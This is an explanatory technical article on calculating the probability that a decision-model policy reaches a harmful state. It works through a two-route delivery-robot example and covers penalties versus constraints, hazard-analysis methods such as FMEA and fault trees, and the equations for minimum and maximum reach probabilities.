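# Calculating the probability that a policy reaches a harmful state, as a check on decision models

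## Policies, harmful states and the probability of reaching one

A planning system is software that uses a model of the world to choose actions, such as routing a delivery robot through a building or setting the valves of a chemical plant. The model lists the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability of every outcome and a penalty or reward for each step. From these, a program works out the rule for choosing actions that gives the best expected total. Following that rule can still end some runs in a collision or an explosion. An analyst who has the model and the rule can calculate, or at least estimate, the probability of such an outcome.

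The people responsible can compare this probability with the risk they are willing to accept. They can also use it to check the model. If the best policy has an unacceptable chance of causing harm, the model's costs, probabilities or list of actions may not reflect what the designer wanted, and somebody has to find out which. Engineers in other fields already ask for such probabilities. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the probability that an airbag fails to deploy on demand as a typical example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*.

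### A robot with two routes

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), or "decision model" for short, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A reward is a negative cost. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

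A fictional robot carries parcels from a depot D to a goal. It can follow a long, level route, or go to a stairhead H and cross a flight of stairs. Crossing sometimes fails harmlessly, which returns the robot to the depot. Each unit of cost is one minute of travel.

| State | Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | take the long route | 5 | goal 0.999, fall 0.001 |
| D | go to the stairhead | 1 | H, with certainty |
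| H | cross the stairs | 1 | goal 0.90, fall 0.01, back to D 0.09 |

The trip ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls. The fall is the harmful state, meaning the analyst has marked it as a state the robot should not enter.

A policy is a rule that gives the action for every state, or the probability π(a | s) of each action a in state s. This robot has only one real choice, at the depot, so only the stair policy and the long-route policy matter. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward according to the decision model, which here means the lowest expected total cost.

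Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains. The random process left over is the induced Markov chain, and its transition probabilities are averages over the policy's choices:

Pπ(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

Forejt and colleagues point out that a whole run has a probability only after we choose a policy. For example, we can't calculate how likely a robot is to fall without specifying its policy.

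### The reach probability

The reach probability is the probability that a policy, from a given start, ever enters a harmful state. If B is the set of harmful states and sₜ the state after t actions, then

Reach(s, π) = Pr(sₜ ∈ B for some t ≥ 0 | s₀ = s, policy π).

Often the question is whether a policy reaches a harmful state within a limited number of steps, called the horizon. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) covers both limited and unlimited horizons with one definition, in which the state must enter the harmful set after at most k transitions and k may be infinite.

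For the robot, the probability of a fall can be found by solving a small set of linear equations. A trip from the depot ends in a fall about 1.1% of the time under the stair policy and 0.1% under the long-route policy. The stair policy's probability is slightly higher than the 1% risk of a single crossing because 9% of crossings end back at the depot, and the robot then tries the stairs again.

The reach probability depends on both the starting state and the horizon, which is the number of actions counted. A robot that starts at the stairhead has to cross, so its reach probability is about 1.0% even under the long-route policy. With a horizon of one action, the stair policy has a reach probability of zero, because the robot has only rolled to the stairhead, and it looks safer than the long route. Its reach probability is 1% after two actions and 1.09% after four, and it continues to rise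 towards 1.1%. A reach probability cannot fall as the horizon gets longer. *EigenSafe*, a 2025 paper on learned safety measures for robots, starts from the same fact, that the probability of having stayed safe cannot rise with time.

The lowest and highest reach probabilities that any policy in the decision model can have, Pmin and Pmax, show what the best and worst policies would achieve. From the depot they are 0.1% and 1.1%. The gap can be much wider. In the running example of Forejt and colleagues, a system can carry out a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise restarts, or by a risky one, which succeeds or fails completely with equal probability. Pmin for failure is 0, because a policy that always picks the safe procedure never fails, and Pmax is 0.5, because a policy that picks the risky procedure fails half the time.

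Pmin shows whether a high risk comes from the policy or from the starting state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) define the set of starting states for which Pmin is at most a tolerance α. No policy can meet the tolerance from a state outside that set. With α at 0.5%, the robot's depot is in the set but the stairhead is not.

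### Why an optimal policy can still be unsafe

Designers usually make a planner avoid a harmful state by adding a penalty for entering it. Suppose the robot's designer sets a penalty of 200 for a fall, far more than the travel costs of 1 and 5. The stair policy has an expected travel cost of about 2.20, which exceeds 2 because of the repeated attempts, and an expected penalty of 0.011 × 200, also about 2.20. Its total is about 4.40. The total for the long route is 5 + 0.001 × 200, or 5.20. The stair policy is therefore optimal, even though it makes the robot eleven times as likely to fall as the long route does.

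The stairs are the correct choice under a penalty of 200, which makes one minute of travel equivalent to half a percentage point of fall probability. They save 2.8 minutes, enough to justify up to 1.4 extra points, and add only 1.0. The long route becomes optimal when the penalty exceeds about 280. But the designer who entered 200 got back only a policy and perhaps an expected cost of 4.40, without the 1.1% probability of a fall.

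Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object to large penalties because, although the optimal policy will tend to avoid the error states, the probability of entering one remains unknown. They also doubt that reward and harm belong in one sum. In a chemical plant, where the reward is the yield, it seems wrong to them to include an explosion that could kill people in the same figure. They therefore keep a second total, which adds 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, without the usual discounting (giving later amounts less weight). The expected value of this total is exactly the probability of reaching an error state.

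So expected reward and reach probability are both expectations over the same induced Markov chain. Expected reward adds up the effects of both time saved and falls, so one can offset the other, whereas reach probability counts only whether a run reaches the harmful state.

A small experiment by Geibel and Wysotzki suggests that lowering risk may reduce reward only slightly. They put an agent on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges, where each move had a 0.21 probability of not going as intended. The policy with the best value scored 0.46 on average, about 4% more than the 0.442 of the policy with the lowest risk, but it put two more starting squares over the risk limit of 13%. The variance of the rewards would not have revealed the danger, because it was no higher for a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible than for one that headed for the goals.

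Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that, in deep learning generally, a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off, and the level of harm merely results from that trade-off. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning. Ramirez et al. grant that penalties suit soft preferences and that the resulting level of harm can still be measured. But with a penalty alone, there is no stated level to compare that measurement with.

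A reward function for a self-driving car implies an acceptable crash rate, and in published examples that rate can be very high. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Of the nine reward functions they could score this way, seven scored the crash above staying parked. For the other two, they calculated the crash rate below which driving scores higher than staying parked. The lower of the two rates was 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply, and a lenient penalty can help a learning program get started. Even so, it is hard to believe that any of the designers would have chosen such a crash rate as a target.

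The designer could keep this robot off the stairs by raising the penalty above 280, but the threshold depends on the building. In a building where the long route took 8 minutes instead of 5, the threshold would be about 580. The robot would then go up the stairs with a penalty of 400, even though that penalty is more than enough in the first building.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured a threshold of this sort in simulated heating and cooling systems. They call it the shadow price, meaning the extra cost of meeting the comfort requirement, in the units of the penalty weight. On the 30 training scenarios, a controller with a weight of 10,000 performed as well as one that treated comfort as a fixed constraint. With a weight of 3,000 it let comfort losses grow sixfold to save 3% on energy and carbon,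 and with 1,000 it practically abandoned the requirement. On 48 new buildings, the weight of 10,000 did 3.9% worse than the constraint because the shadow price varied from building to building. Discomfort is less serious than a fall, and Chen and colleagues also found that a penalty beats a constraint when the requirement is worth less than it costs to meet. But their result about how well a weight carries over to new conditions applies to the robot too.

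A penalty also works poorly for limits between the extremes. Suppose the owner accepts a fall on 0.5% of trips. A robot that chooses its route at random at the start of each trip, taking the stairs 40% of the time, would meet that limit and average 3.9 minutes. No penalty makes this policy the only best choice. The stairs are always better when the penalty is below the threshold, the long route is always better when it is above, and every mixture of the two is equally good when it is at the threshold.

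### One action, one trip, a thousand trips

The risk of a whole trip can be much higher than the risk of any single action, because the robot may repeat a risky action. In the current example, crossing the stairs carries a 1% chance of a fall, and the whole trip carries 1.1%. Suppose instead that each crossing succeeds with probability 0.09, returns the robot to the depot with probability 0.90, and still causes a fall with probability 0.01. The robot then makes ten attempts on average, and 10% of trips end in a fall.

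The same difficulty arises with shields, which are programs that block or replace a system's unsafe actions. Whether an action is safe enough depends on what the policy does elsewhere. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) examine shields that block an action only when it raises the risk by more than a set factor. In one small example, the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is 0.1. The shield allows one action in the first state and another in the second, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit. In another example, the limit is 0.5 and chance decides which of two states comes next. A policy can take a risky action in either state if it takes a safe action in the other, but a policy that takes the risky action in both is certain to reach the bad state.

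Making a risky action rare may not reduce the probability of harm either, if the process runs long enough. In an example from *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026), the probability of eventually reaching the bad state is β for every fixed positive probability of taking the risky action, because the action's probability appears in both the numerator and denominator of the formula and cancels. Taking the action only once in a thousand steps delays reaching the bad state but doesn't make it less likely.

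The chance of a fall also accumulates across trips. Suppose a policy has reach probability p on each trip, the trips are independent, and someone repairs or replaces the robot after each fall. The chance of at least one fall in n trips is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Trips | At least one fall, stairs | At least one fall, long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 67% | 9.5% |
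| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63% |

Over a thousand trips, the owner should expect about eleven falls if every trip uses the stairs and about one if every trip uses the long route. A limit on the reach probability therefore means little unless it is stated for a given exposure, such as one trip, a year or a whole fleet. If the owner wants the chance of any fall in a thousand trips to stay below 1%, the risk per trip must be no more than about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the risk on the long route. Pmin is 0.1%, so no policy in this decision model can meet that limit, however large the penalty for a fall. The owner needs a lift, a handrail or some other action that the model does not yet contain.

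### How bad is the harm?

The reach probability depends only on whether a policy enters the set of harmful states and ignores what happens there. *EigenSafe* explicitly merges every kind of failure into a single unsafe state. For the robot, this simplification could reverse the advice. A fall on the stairs might do 100 euros of damage, while a fall on the long route might leave the robot under a lorry and do 5,000 euros of damage. The expected damage per trip would then be 1.10 euros by the stairs and 5 euros by the long route, even though the long route has the lower reach probability.

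Reward functions often have the same gap. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, the simplest way to represent safety is a fixed negative number for any collision, set by hand, and zero otherwise. A designer who wants severity to count has to add it, for instance by using the car's speed at impact. A drive that almost ends in a collision also scores the same as a careful one, just as it does in a reach probability. The road-safety measures that Knox and colleagues review include miles per collision, which ignores severity, and miles per fatality, which counts only the worst cases. An analyst can account for severity in a decision model by sorting the harmful states into groups and calculating a separate reach probability for each.

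## Deciding which states count as harmful

Every reach probability depends on which states the analyst counts as harmful. The robot model counts only the fall, and that choice looks obvious because the model is so small. A real delivery robot can also crush a foot, block a fire exit or lose a patient's medicine. The analyst has to turn each of these harms into a condition that a program can check, and the calculated risk doesn't include any harm left off the list.

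### From a worry to a property

A decision model of a robot describes each state by variables such as position, speed and tilt. The analyst picks a condition on these variables, for example a tilt of more than 45 degrees, and gives it a label such as "fall". Every state that meets the condition then counts as harmful. If the limit were 30 degrees instead, the label would also cover wobbles from which the robot recovers, so the probability of reaching a harmful state would be at least as high and probably higher.

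A label identifies a set of states but not when a run reaches them, so analysts specify timing by writing a property in a notation such as PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). "F fall" means that a run eventually enters a state with the label "fall", and "F≤k fall" means that it does so within k steps. "A U B", or "A until B", means that the run reaches a B state and that A holds at every step before then. Adding a limit on the probability turns the property into a test, so P≤0.005 [F fall] is true if at most 0.5% of runs reach a fall state. PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities from a written model, also accepts P=? in place of the limit and returns the probability.

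| Worry | Property | Stair policy | Long-route policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls at some point | P=? [F fall] | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| The robot falls within two actions | P=? [F≤2 fall] | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| The robot delivers within two actions, without a fall | P=? [¬fall U≤2 goal] | 90% | 99.9% |

Of the 10% of stair trips left out of the 90% in the last row, only a small part end in harm: after two actions, 1% of all trips have ended in a fall and 9% have brought the robot back to the depot. The "until" matters more in a building where a caretaker puts a fallen robot back on its wheels, because the robot could then fall and still reach the goal. "F goal" would count that trip as a success, but "¬fall U goal" would not.

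If each severity group has its own label, the separate probabilities may add up to more than the probability of any harm, because a single run can include both a fall and a crushed foot.

### Four methods for drawing up the list

Engineers were listing what can go wrong long before anyone applied decision models to robots. Teikari's *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* compares three traditional methods and a newer one for the digital control systems of nuclear plants.

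In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list what each component of a system does and how it can fail, then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The product of these ratings is the risk priority number. For the robot, one failure might be a motor that stalls on the stairs and lets the robot roll back, with ratings of 7, 3 and 4 and a risk priority number of 84. The effects of the listed failures are candidates for harmful states. But engineers usually consider one failure at a time, so they tend to miss small failures that do damage only in combination. The ranking can also place rare disasters below minor harms. For example, a fatal failure that is very unlikely and easy to detect gets 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, while a scratch with ratings of 2, 3 and 3 gets 18.

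NASA relied on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and other qualitative methods for years. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), one calculation had produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from using numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team goes through the intended design section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" with quantities such as flow or pressure. For the robot, the team might discuss "more speed" at the stairhead. The team records the deviations in a table with their causes and consequences. Deviations are easy to turn into labels, such as a speed above half a metre per second within a metre of the stairs. The team is likely to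 overlook harm that happens while every quantity is within its intended range.

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from a harm and works back to its causes, joining them with OR gates, where one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must occur. For example, a robot might fall if its edge sensor fails, or if a wheel slips and the brake fails. This is already a logical condition on the model's variables, so the analyst can use it to label harmful states. However, fault trees cover only the harms that someone has built a tree for, and their probabilities can be far too low if they miss a shared cause of failure. If two brakes each fail independently on 1% of trips, both fail on 0.01% of trips. If a flat battery also disables both on 0.1% of trips, both fail on about 0.11%, eleven times as often.

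*Fault Tree Analysis Including Component Dependencies* (Tolo and Andrews) calls the assumption that failures are independent the most critical limitation of traditional fault trees. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the builders had not kept their control cables apart.

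Analysts using the newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treat safety as a control problem and also look for accidents in which no part breaks. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the work into four steps. Analysts name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, diagram who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, and work out how those actions could happen. VTT, a Finnish research institute, defines a hazard in STPA as a system state that comes before a loss, which is close to the definition a decision model needs.

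*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes while landing. Its legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration triggers the touchdown signal, and the computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. A failure mode and effects analysis could easily miss this, because every part may have worked as intended. A decision model could miss it too. In a Markov decision process, the policy chooses actions based on the true state, so a model with altitude as its only variable cannot reproduce the accident. The analyst needs to add a variable for the touchdown signal and make the policy depend only on that signal.

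STPA does not produce probabilities, and analysts using it can still overlook a scenario. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the last step, to help new practitioners who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps.

### Turning a failure table into a decision model

An FMEA table lists failures and countermeasures but does not show which countermeasure to take next. *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Luttermann, Baake and colleagues, 2023) converts such a table into an MDP and uses it to choose treatments for patients. In the paper's lung example, too much fluid in the tissue eventually leaves the lung unable to exchange enough gas.

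In the MDP, each bodily quantity can be too low, normal or too high. A state records which of these values are still possible for each quantity. One quantity has seven possible sets of values, from "certainly normal" to "could be anything", so ten quantities have about 280 million combinations. The actions are the table's tests and treatments. A test with a detectability rating of D succeeds with probability (10 − D)/9, split equally among the possible results. If the test fails, the state doesn't change. The reward is higher when the failures the doctor cannot yet rule out have low risk priority numbers.

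The conversion saves a lot of manual work, but an analyst should be careful about calculating a reach probability from the result, because the formula turns ratings made for ranking failures into probabilities. Luttermann and colleagues mention (10 − D)/10 as an alternative. Under that formula a test with the best rating fails one time in ten, whereas under the first it never fails. The difference may not matter for ranking treatments, but it could easily account for most of a small probability of harm.

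A state in this model also describes what the doctor knows, and the patient's actual condition may be worse. If a patient's lungs are failing and nobody has tested them, the state still includes "normal" as a possibility. Labelling states as harmful when gas exchange is "certainly too low" would therefore mean calculating the probability that the doctor finds the problem, which a policy could reduce by never testing.

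The reward is also a problem, because Luttermann and colleagues make it infinite for a state in which every failure has been ruled out. If this is taken literally, a policy with a 10% chance of reaching such a state has the same infinite expected reward as one with a 99% chance, and only the reach probability distinguishes them.

### Harm that depends on the path

Some harm depends on how the system reached a state. Suppose the robot's motor burns out after three failed crossings in one trip. The state "at the depot" is the same after no failures as after two, so labels on the robot's position can't identify the danger. The analyst can add a failure counter to the state, which increases the model from four states to nine. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.09³, so the motor burns out on about 0.07% of stair trips. Other harm builds up over many trips. A hospital robot that always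 serves the north ward last may do nothing wrong on any one morning, so the state has to include a longer history to capture the harm.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that safety is a property of policies, and that sorting states or actions into safe and unsafe ones does not work. In their example, a system starts in state S and can end up in state E, which it can never leave. A policy that takes action a and then keeps alternating between a and b is safe at a level of 0.8. A policy that takes a once and then c forever is certain to end in E. Both policies take action a in S and pass through state B, so forbidding that action or that state would rule out the safe policy, while allowing both would still permit the unsafe one.

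This is a good argument against ruling out risky states in advance, and shields have a similar problem when they judge actions one at a time. It is a weaker argument against marking harmful states. E is clearly harmful in the example, and the probability of reaching it is what distinguishes the two policies. An analyst can mark which end states are harmful and use the calculation to assess the states before them.

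Moldovan and Abbeel's own definition doesn't need a list of harms. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the system at a random time, a return policy can bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ. A crashed robot helicopter cannot fly home, so the definition covers every kind of crash, including those nobody anticipated. The return policy must also work without knowledge that the system lacks. If the way back is through one of two doors and the robot doesn't know which, the certainty that a way back exists isn't enough to make the policy δ-safe.

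Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can handle. They used it to explore grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. The definition of δ-safety also misses harm from which the system itself recovers, so a robot that knocks someone over and then drives home still satisfies it.

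### States from which harm can no longer be ruled out

A car sliding towards a wall has not crashed yet, but it may be too late for any action to prevent the crash. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, call a state unsafe if no policy starting from it can guarantee that the system avoids the failure states. The unsafe region is the set of all such states. Their models list the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities.

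One of their algorithms, Prop-U, works backwards from the failure states:

1. Put every failure state in the unsafe region.
2. Mark every action that might lead into the region.
3. If all the actions in some state are marked, add that state to the region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

For the delivery robot, the unsafe region starts with the fall. It also includes the stairhead, because the only action there is to cross the stairs, which might lead to a fall. It includes the depot too, because the long route might lead to a fall and the only other action leads to the stairhead. Every state except the goal is therefore unsafe. These are the states where Pmin is above zero, so a risk of 0.1% is treated the same as a certainty. Huh and Yang's version, with a tolerance of 0.5%, classed the depot as acceptable. An unsafe region without probabilities is most useful where complete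 safety is achievable. If the long route carried no risk, the depot would be safe, and Schmalz and Jain would call the choice to go to the stairhead a fault, because it takes the robot from a safe state to an unsafe one. A designer can repair a policy by looking for such faults.

Prop-U runs in time proportional to the size of the model, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because it has to work through too many unsafe states. An earlier algorithm, TarjanSafe, searches forwards from the starting state and often has to look at only a small part of the model. In the worst case, though, it follows every path separately. Schmalz and Jain built a family of models in which d layers give only 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ paths, so 30 layers give 62 states and about a billion paths. Their new algorithm, iPI, starts with a policy, tries to prove it safe and changes it as little as possible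 whenever it finds an unsafe state. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the existing benchmarks and scaled exponentially better on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

An analyst who has marked the crash as harmful does not need to mark the skid before it if the horizon is unlimited, because the run will reach the crash anyway. With a short horizon, the calculation may stop during the skid and count the run as safe. It makes more sense then to add only the states in which Pmin is close to 1, rather than the whole unsafe region. That region includes the stairhead, so adding all of it would give the stair policy a reach probability of 100%, although only about 1% of its trips end in a fall.

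### What people overlook when they are shown a list

All of these calculations start from a list of harms that people have drawn up. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list has large gaps. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch would cause. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and one for "all other problems". Other students saw a tree without three of the named branches. If these students had allowed for the missing causes, they would have added the full share of those branches to "all other problems".

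The figures are from Slovic and colleagues. The last column is the total that people with the full tree assigned to the missing branches and to "all other problems".

| Who saw which tree | People | Share given to "all other" | Share if they had allowed for the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | n/a |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
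| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | n/a |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students with a shortened tree moved only about 16% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the second group moved about 28%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, although there were only 29 mechanics and they still left more than half of the missing share out of that category. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust completely.

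In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This may be the more worrying result for anyone estimating a probability of harm, because a gap in the list can lower the total probability as well as distort each cause's share of it. The 1978 paper, *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation*, also found that a branch seemed more important to people when it was split in two. *Support Theory* (1994) generalizes this into a rule that describing a possibility in more detail raises its judged probability.

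Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested several explanations and put most weight on availability, meaning that people judge by the causes that come easily to mind, and causes left off the page are harder to think of. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), think people start by giving every listed category equal probability and then adjust too little. They found the bias even in leading experts on decision analysis, and argue that the earlier explanations cannot fully account for it.

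The 1978 figures suggest that equal shares don't fully explain the results either. The missing branches and "all other problems" make up four of the seven categories in the full tree and one of the four in the shortened tree. Someone who gave every category an equal share would assign them 57% in the full tree and 25% in the shortened one, a drop of 32 points. The two groups of students dropped by 33 and 38 points. Adjusting from equal shares in the right direction would have made the drop smaller than 32 points, so the students can hardly have done that, and some of the missing causes probably never occurred to them.

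The tendency towards equal shares has held up fairly well, though it now looks weaker. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated, with 603 Americans, four studies from 2003 that used questions such as whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. People can treat such a question as a choice between two possibilities or among seven. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) counts seven of the eleven effects as in the original direction but smaller, and two as indistinguishable from zero. Ding and Feldman did not repeat the fault-tree experiment.

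### Can the list be complete?

A reviewer who receives a finished list of harmful states may not notice what is missing, like the students with the shortened tree, so it is better to ask for the reviewer's own list first. The overlap between the two lists then gives a rough estimate of how many harms both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 harms, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 15 harms are also 60% of all harms, the total is 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious harms and miss the obscure ones.

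No method can show that a list of harmful states is complete. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that anyone who assumes a complete list of outcomes in effect assumes that they know every possibility before they decide. Slovic and colleagues write that the DC-10 airliner's designers did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. The designers knew both the hold and the controls well but missed the connection between them.

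As a partial remedy, the analyst can add a catch-all state, "some other harm", to the model and give it a small probability for each action. Records of past incidents can supply that probability, because they include accidents that nobody predicted. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, and that figure covers every cause of failure, including any an engineer would have left out of a fault tree. Suppose the robot's owner has a log of 100,000 trips by the long route, with 100 falls and 50 other accidents. The catch-all state then has a probability of 0.05% per trip, which raises the total risk of the long route from 0.1% to 0.15%.

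The log contains no trips by the stairs, however, so the owner has to guess how often other accidents would happen there. If the owner uses 0.05% for both routes, the difference between them stays the same, so the catch-all state makes the total more realistic but doesn't help much with the choice. If most of the 50 accidents involved cars, the same figure would also overstate the risk on the stairs. A new kind of system has no log at all, and even a long log may not contain the worst case. Slovic and colleagues quote a study of flood plains in which managers seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about.

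The calculation can miss even a well-known harm if the model lacks the variables to describe it. Suppose a robot that has fallen on the stairs blocks the way out during a fire. If the model's only variables are the robot's position, speed and tilt, no condition on them can distinguish a blocked escape route from an ordinary fall. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the reward depends on the same variables. If the analyst creates a label "blocked escape" that no state satisfies, PRISM will return a probability of zero, just as it would for a harm that could never happen. To get a meaningful probability, the analyst has to add variables for the fire alarm and for people on the stairs, and then find out how often the alarm goes off and how many people use the stairs when it does.

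## Calculating the probability exactly from a known model

After labelling the harmful states, the analyst can use the transition probabilities and ordinary algebra to calculate the probability that a policy reaches one of them. The result is exact for the model, so any error in the model's probabilities carries over into it.

### The equations for a fixed policy

Let x(s) be the reach probability from state s under a policy π. Three rules determine it:

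- x(s) = 1 if s is harmful
- x(s) = 0 if no series of transitions leads from s to a harmful state
- x(s) = Σₛ′ Pπ(s′ | s) · x(s′) for every other state

The averaging rule holds because a run from s has to take one step, and after that only the new state matters. The rule gives one linear equation for each state whose value isn't already fixed at 0 or 1.

Under the stair policy, the depot D and the stairhead H are the two unknowns. The robot always rolls from the depot to the stairhead, so x(D) = x(H). A crossing ends at the goal, in a fall or back at the depot, so

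x(H) = 0.90 · 0 + 0.01 · 1 + 0.09 · x(D).

Both unknowns therefore equal x, where x = 0.01 + 0.09x, so 0.91x = 0.01 and x = 0.01/0.91, or about 0.01099. Of every 91 crossings that end a trip, 90 deliver the parcel and one results in a fall. Under the long-route policy, x(D) is 0.001 and x(H) is 0.01 + 0.09 · 0.001 = 0.01009.

Without the rule for zeros, the equations have more than one solution. The robot never leaves the goal, so the averaging rule gives x(goal) = x(goal), which is true of any number. If x(goal) is 1, the stair equation becomes x = 0.90 + 0.01 + 0.09x, which gives x = 1. Both a 1.1% risk and a certain fall would then satisfy the equations. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, point out that setting x to 1 for every state always solves the equations without the rule, and that the true reach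 probabilities are the smallest solution.

The same backward search as in Prop-U can find the states that have no chance of reaching harm. A fixed policy leaves no choice of action, so the search adds a state to the unsafe region if any of its transitions leads there. States outside the region get the value 0. The search depends only on which transitions are possible, so rounding errors cannot affect it. Every remaining state has some chance of leading to harm, and once the zeros are set, the equations have exactly one solution.

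### Counting the steps

For a limited horizon, the program works backwards from the end. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of entering a harmful state within k more actions. Then x₀(s) is 1 in harmful states and 0 elsewhere, harmful states keep the value 1, and for the others

xₖ(s) = Σₛ′ Pπ(s′ | s) · xₖ₋₁(s′).

Each row of the following table depends only on the row above it. The depot's value is the stairhead's previous value, and the stairhead's value is 0.01 plus 0.09 times the depot's previous value.

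| Actions left | From the depot, stair policy | From the stairhead, stair policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.09% |
| 4 | 1.09% | 1.09% |

Finding the probability of reaching a harmful state within k steps takes exactly k rounds of this calculation. If the number of steps is unlimited, the values approach the solution of the linear equations but may never reach it.

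### The lowest and highest probability over all policies

To get Pmax, the program replaces the average under a fixed policy with the highest average that any action offers:

Pmax(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Pmax(s′).

Pmin uses the minimum instead. At the depot, this is the smaller of 0.001 for the long route and 0.01009 for the stairhead, so Pmin is 0.001. For Pmax, the stairs give the larger value, which is again 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011.

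These equations cover only policies that always take the same action in the same state, which researchers call memoryless. No policy that uses the history or chooses actions at random can do better, because the future depends only on the current state. The best action in a state is therefore the same on every visit. The number of memoryless policies is finite but can be enormous. For example, 20 states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion policies.

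With a limited horizon, the best action can depend on how many actions remain. Suppose we want the highest probability of a fall within three actions. The stair policy gives 1%. A policy that takes the stairs first, then switches to the long route if it is back at the depot with one action left, gives 0.01 + 0.09 · 0.001, or 1.009%. The program therefore stores a separate choice for each number of remaining actions.

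An action that leaves the state unchanged can also give the equations more than one solution. Suppose the robot can wait at the depot. The equation for Pmax becomes x(D) = max(0.001, x(H), x(D)), and every value of x(D) from 0.011 to 1 solves it. Searching for states with probability zero doesn't help, because the robot can still fall after leaving the depot. With the wait action, the depot is an end component by itself, meaning a set of states in which some policy can keep the system for ever. Model checkers often replace each end component with a single state that has only the actions leading out of it, which removes the wait action here.

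The robot with a waiting action has a true Pmin of 0, because it never falls if it waits forever. It never delivers a parcel either, so a Pmin of 0 doesn't prove that the robot can do its job safely. A better measure is the maximum probability of reaching the goal without a fall, written "¬fall U goal", which is 99.9% for this robot.

The risk of a policy that the analyst can only query, such as a neural network, also lies between Pmin and Pmax. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) query the policy in the states where its choice of action affects safety most. They then delete the actions it did not choose in those states from the model and recalculate the bounds. The bounds can only move closer together, and they meet once every choice is known. In the robot example, one query about the depot is enough to make them meet.

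### Linear programming and policy iteration

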